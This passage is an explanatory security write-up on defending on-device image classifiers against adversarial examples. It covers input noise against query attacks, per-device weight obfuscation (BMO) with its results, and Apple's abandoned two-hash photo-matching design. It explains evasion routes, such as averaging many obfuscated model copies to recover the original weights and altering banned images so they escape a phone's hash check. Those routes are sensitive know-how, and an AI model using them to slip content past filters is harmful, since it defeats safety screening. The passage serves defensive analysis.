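PubDef also needs an added defense against query attacks. After 1,000 queries per image, a score-based attack called Square reduced the CIFAR-10 server's accuracy to 8.8%. Adding a little random noise to each input raised that to 75.6% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 96.1% to 92.6%. With the same noise, an undefended model had 53.2% accuracy under attack. The noise hides the small differences in the server's scores that the attacker measures, but it protects much less against an adversarial image already made on a phone.

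### A different model on every phone

Zhang and colleagues proposed giving each device a model with slightly different weights, so that an attack developed on one phone would fail on others. Their method, boundary-aware model obfuscation (BMO), needs no retraining.

BMO treats the weights feeding each unit in a layer as an arrow, $w_i$. It separates the arrow's length, or magnitude, from its direction, and adds random noise $\Delta_i$ to the direction only:

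$$m_i=\|w_i\|_2,\qquad d_i=\frac{w_i}{m_i},\qquad w_i' = m_i\,\frac{d_i+\Delta_i}{\|d_i+\Delta_i\|_2}.$$

Suppose a unit has weights 3 and 4. The magnitude is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the noise turns the direction to (0.8, 0.6), the new weights are 4 and 3, and the magnitude is still 5.

The noise follows a bell curve whose width is $\alpha$ times the typical spread of the direction values in that layer. BMO adds this noise only to the largest of those values. Altering the top 10% cut FGSM's success rate from 100% to 51%, and altering all the values cut it to about 32%.

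Zhang and colleagues argue that magnitudes govern how a model handles ordinary images, while directions shape the boundaries between its classes, but the split can't be that clean. In a linear model that separates two classes, multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged, so the direction of the weights determines ordinary accuracy too. In their tests, noise in the directions blocked far more attacks than noise in the magnitudes, but it also lowered accuracy by up to 6.55 points, compared with about two for noise in the magnitudes.

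On average, BMO blocked 68.68% of attacks from one phone to another, while the best of the other defenses blocked 22.32%. Accuracy fell by about one point. Some of the other defenses were unlikely to work in this setting. Adversarial training, for example, blocked none of the attacks because every phone still had identical weights and the attacker had a copy of them.

The 68.68% also counts an attack as blocked unless it produced the specific wrong label the attacker wanted. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter usually needs only one kind of error, but in a task with many classes this rule makes the defence look stronger than it is. In tests with APGD, a stronger attack, BMO blocked 35% to 61% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 39% to 62% on ImageNet, depending on the network, and lowered accuracy by two to three points.

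#### Does BMO protect the server?

BMO is mainly meant to protect other phones, but Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks from a phone on the original model, before any noise was added. This is the case that matters to a provider whose server runs the original model.

| Attack made on | Tested on | Blocked at $\alpha=0.6$ (%) | Blocked at $\alpha=1.0$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phone's model | Another phone's model | 75.96 | 89.33 |
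| One phone's model | The original | 64.63 | 91.64 |
| The original | A phone's model | below 45.99 | 45.99 |

An attacker with a single phone would therefore have some trouble fooling the server, but one with many phones could reduce the noise by averaging their copies. Each copy has independent noise around the same original directions, so averaging $k$ copies shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, averaging 36 copies leaves about as much noise as $\alpha = 0.1$ would. The magnitudes are unchanged, so the attacker can read them from any copy.

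Zhang and colleagues considered such an attacker by assuming it had completely recovered the original model. The last row of the table shows the results for this case, in which BMO blocked fewer than half of the attacks on phones even at its strongest setting. If a server runs the original model, this attacker has the server's exact weights, so BMO doesn't block any attacks on it.

If the server runs a larger model, averaging the copies gives the attacker the phone model as it was before the noise was added, so the server is as exposed as it would be with the compression method alone. BMO forces the attacker to collect copies, but this may only require installing the app on several devices or accounts. A provider could slow this down by limiting how many different copies one customer can get.

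### A private second check

A provider can also leave both models unchanged and add another check on the server that is unrelated to the phone's. Apple (2021) planned such a check to detect known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, but later dropped the plan.

The phone would have computed a perceptual hash of each photo, a short code designed to stay the same when someone resizes or crops the picture. It would then have compared the code with an encrypted list, without being able to read the result. Once an account passed a threshold of about 30 matches, Apple's servers could have decrypted small versions of the matching photos and compared them with the known images using "a second, independent perceptual hash". Human reviewers would have seen only the photos that matched again.

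Apple wanted the second hash because someone could alter harmless photos to match the list and get an innocent person reported. The attacker would need the phone's hash algorithm, and the blog Educated Guesswork noted that reverse engineering the software might reveal it. Apple's assurances relied on researchers being able to inspect that code. An attacker who knew the phone's hash would still have had to match the second one without seeing it.

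This design guards against false alarms but not evasion. Someone who altered a banned photo so that the phone's hash no longer matched would not have triggered the second check. To stop evasion, the server has to run its private check on every image and block anything that either check flags.

Suppose an altered image gets past the phone's check 90% of the time and the private server's check 20% of the time, and the two outcomes are independent. If the provider blocks only images that both checks flag, the attacker succeeds 92% of the time. If it blocks images that either check flags, the attacker succeeds 18% of the time. The second rule also raises more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, the two together would flag about 2%.

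Real checks are rarely independent in this sense, because attacks transfer between classifiers trained for the same task. A check that compares image hashes with a private list works differently from a classifier and may share fewer of its weaknesses, but it can only catch images already on the list.
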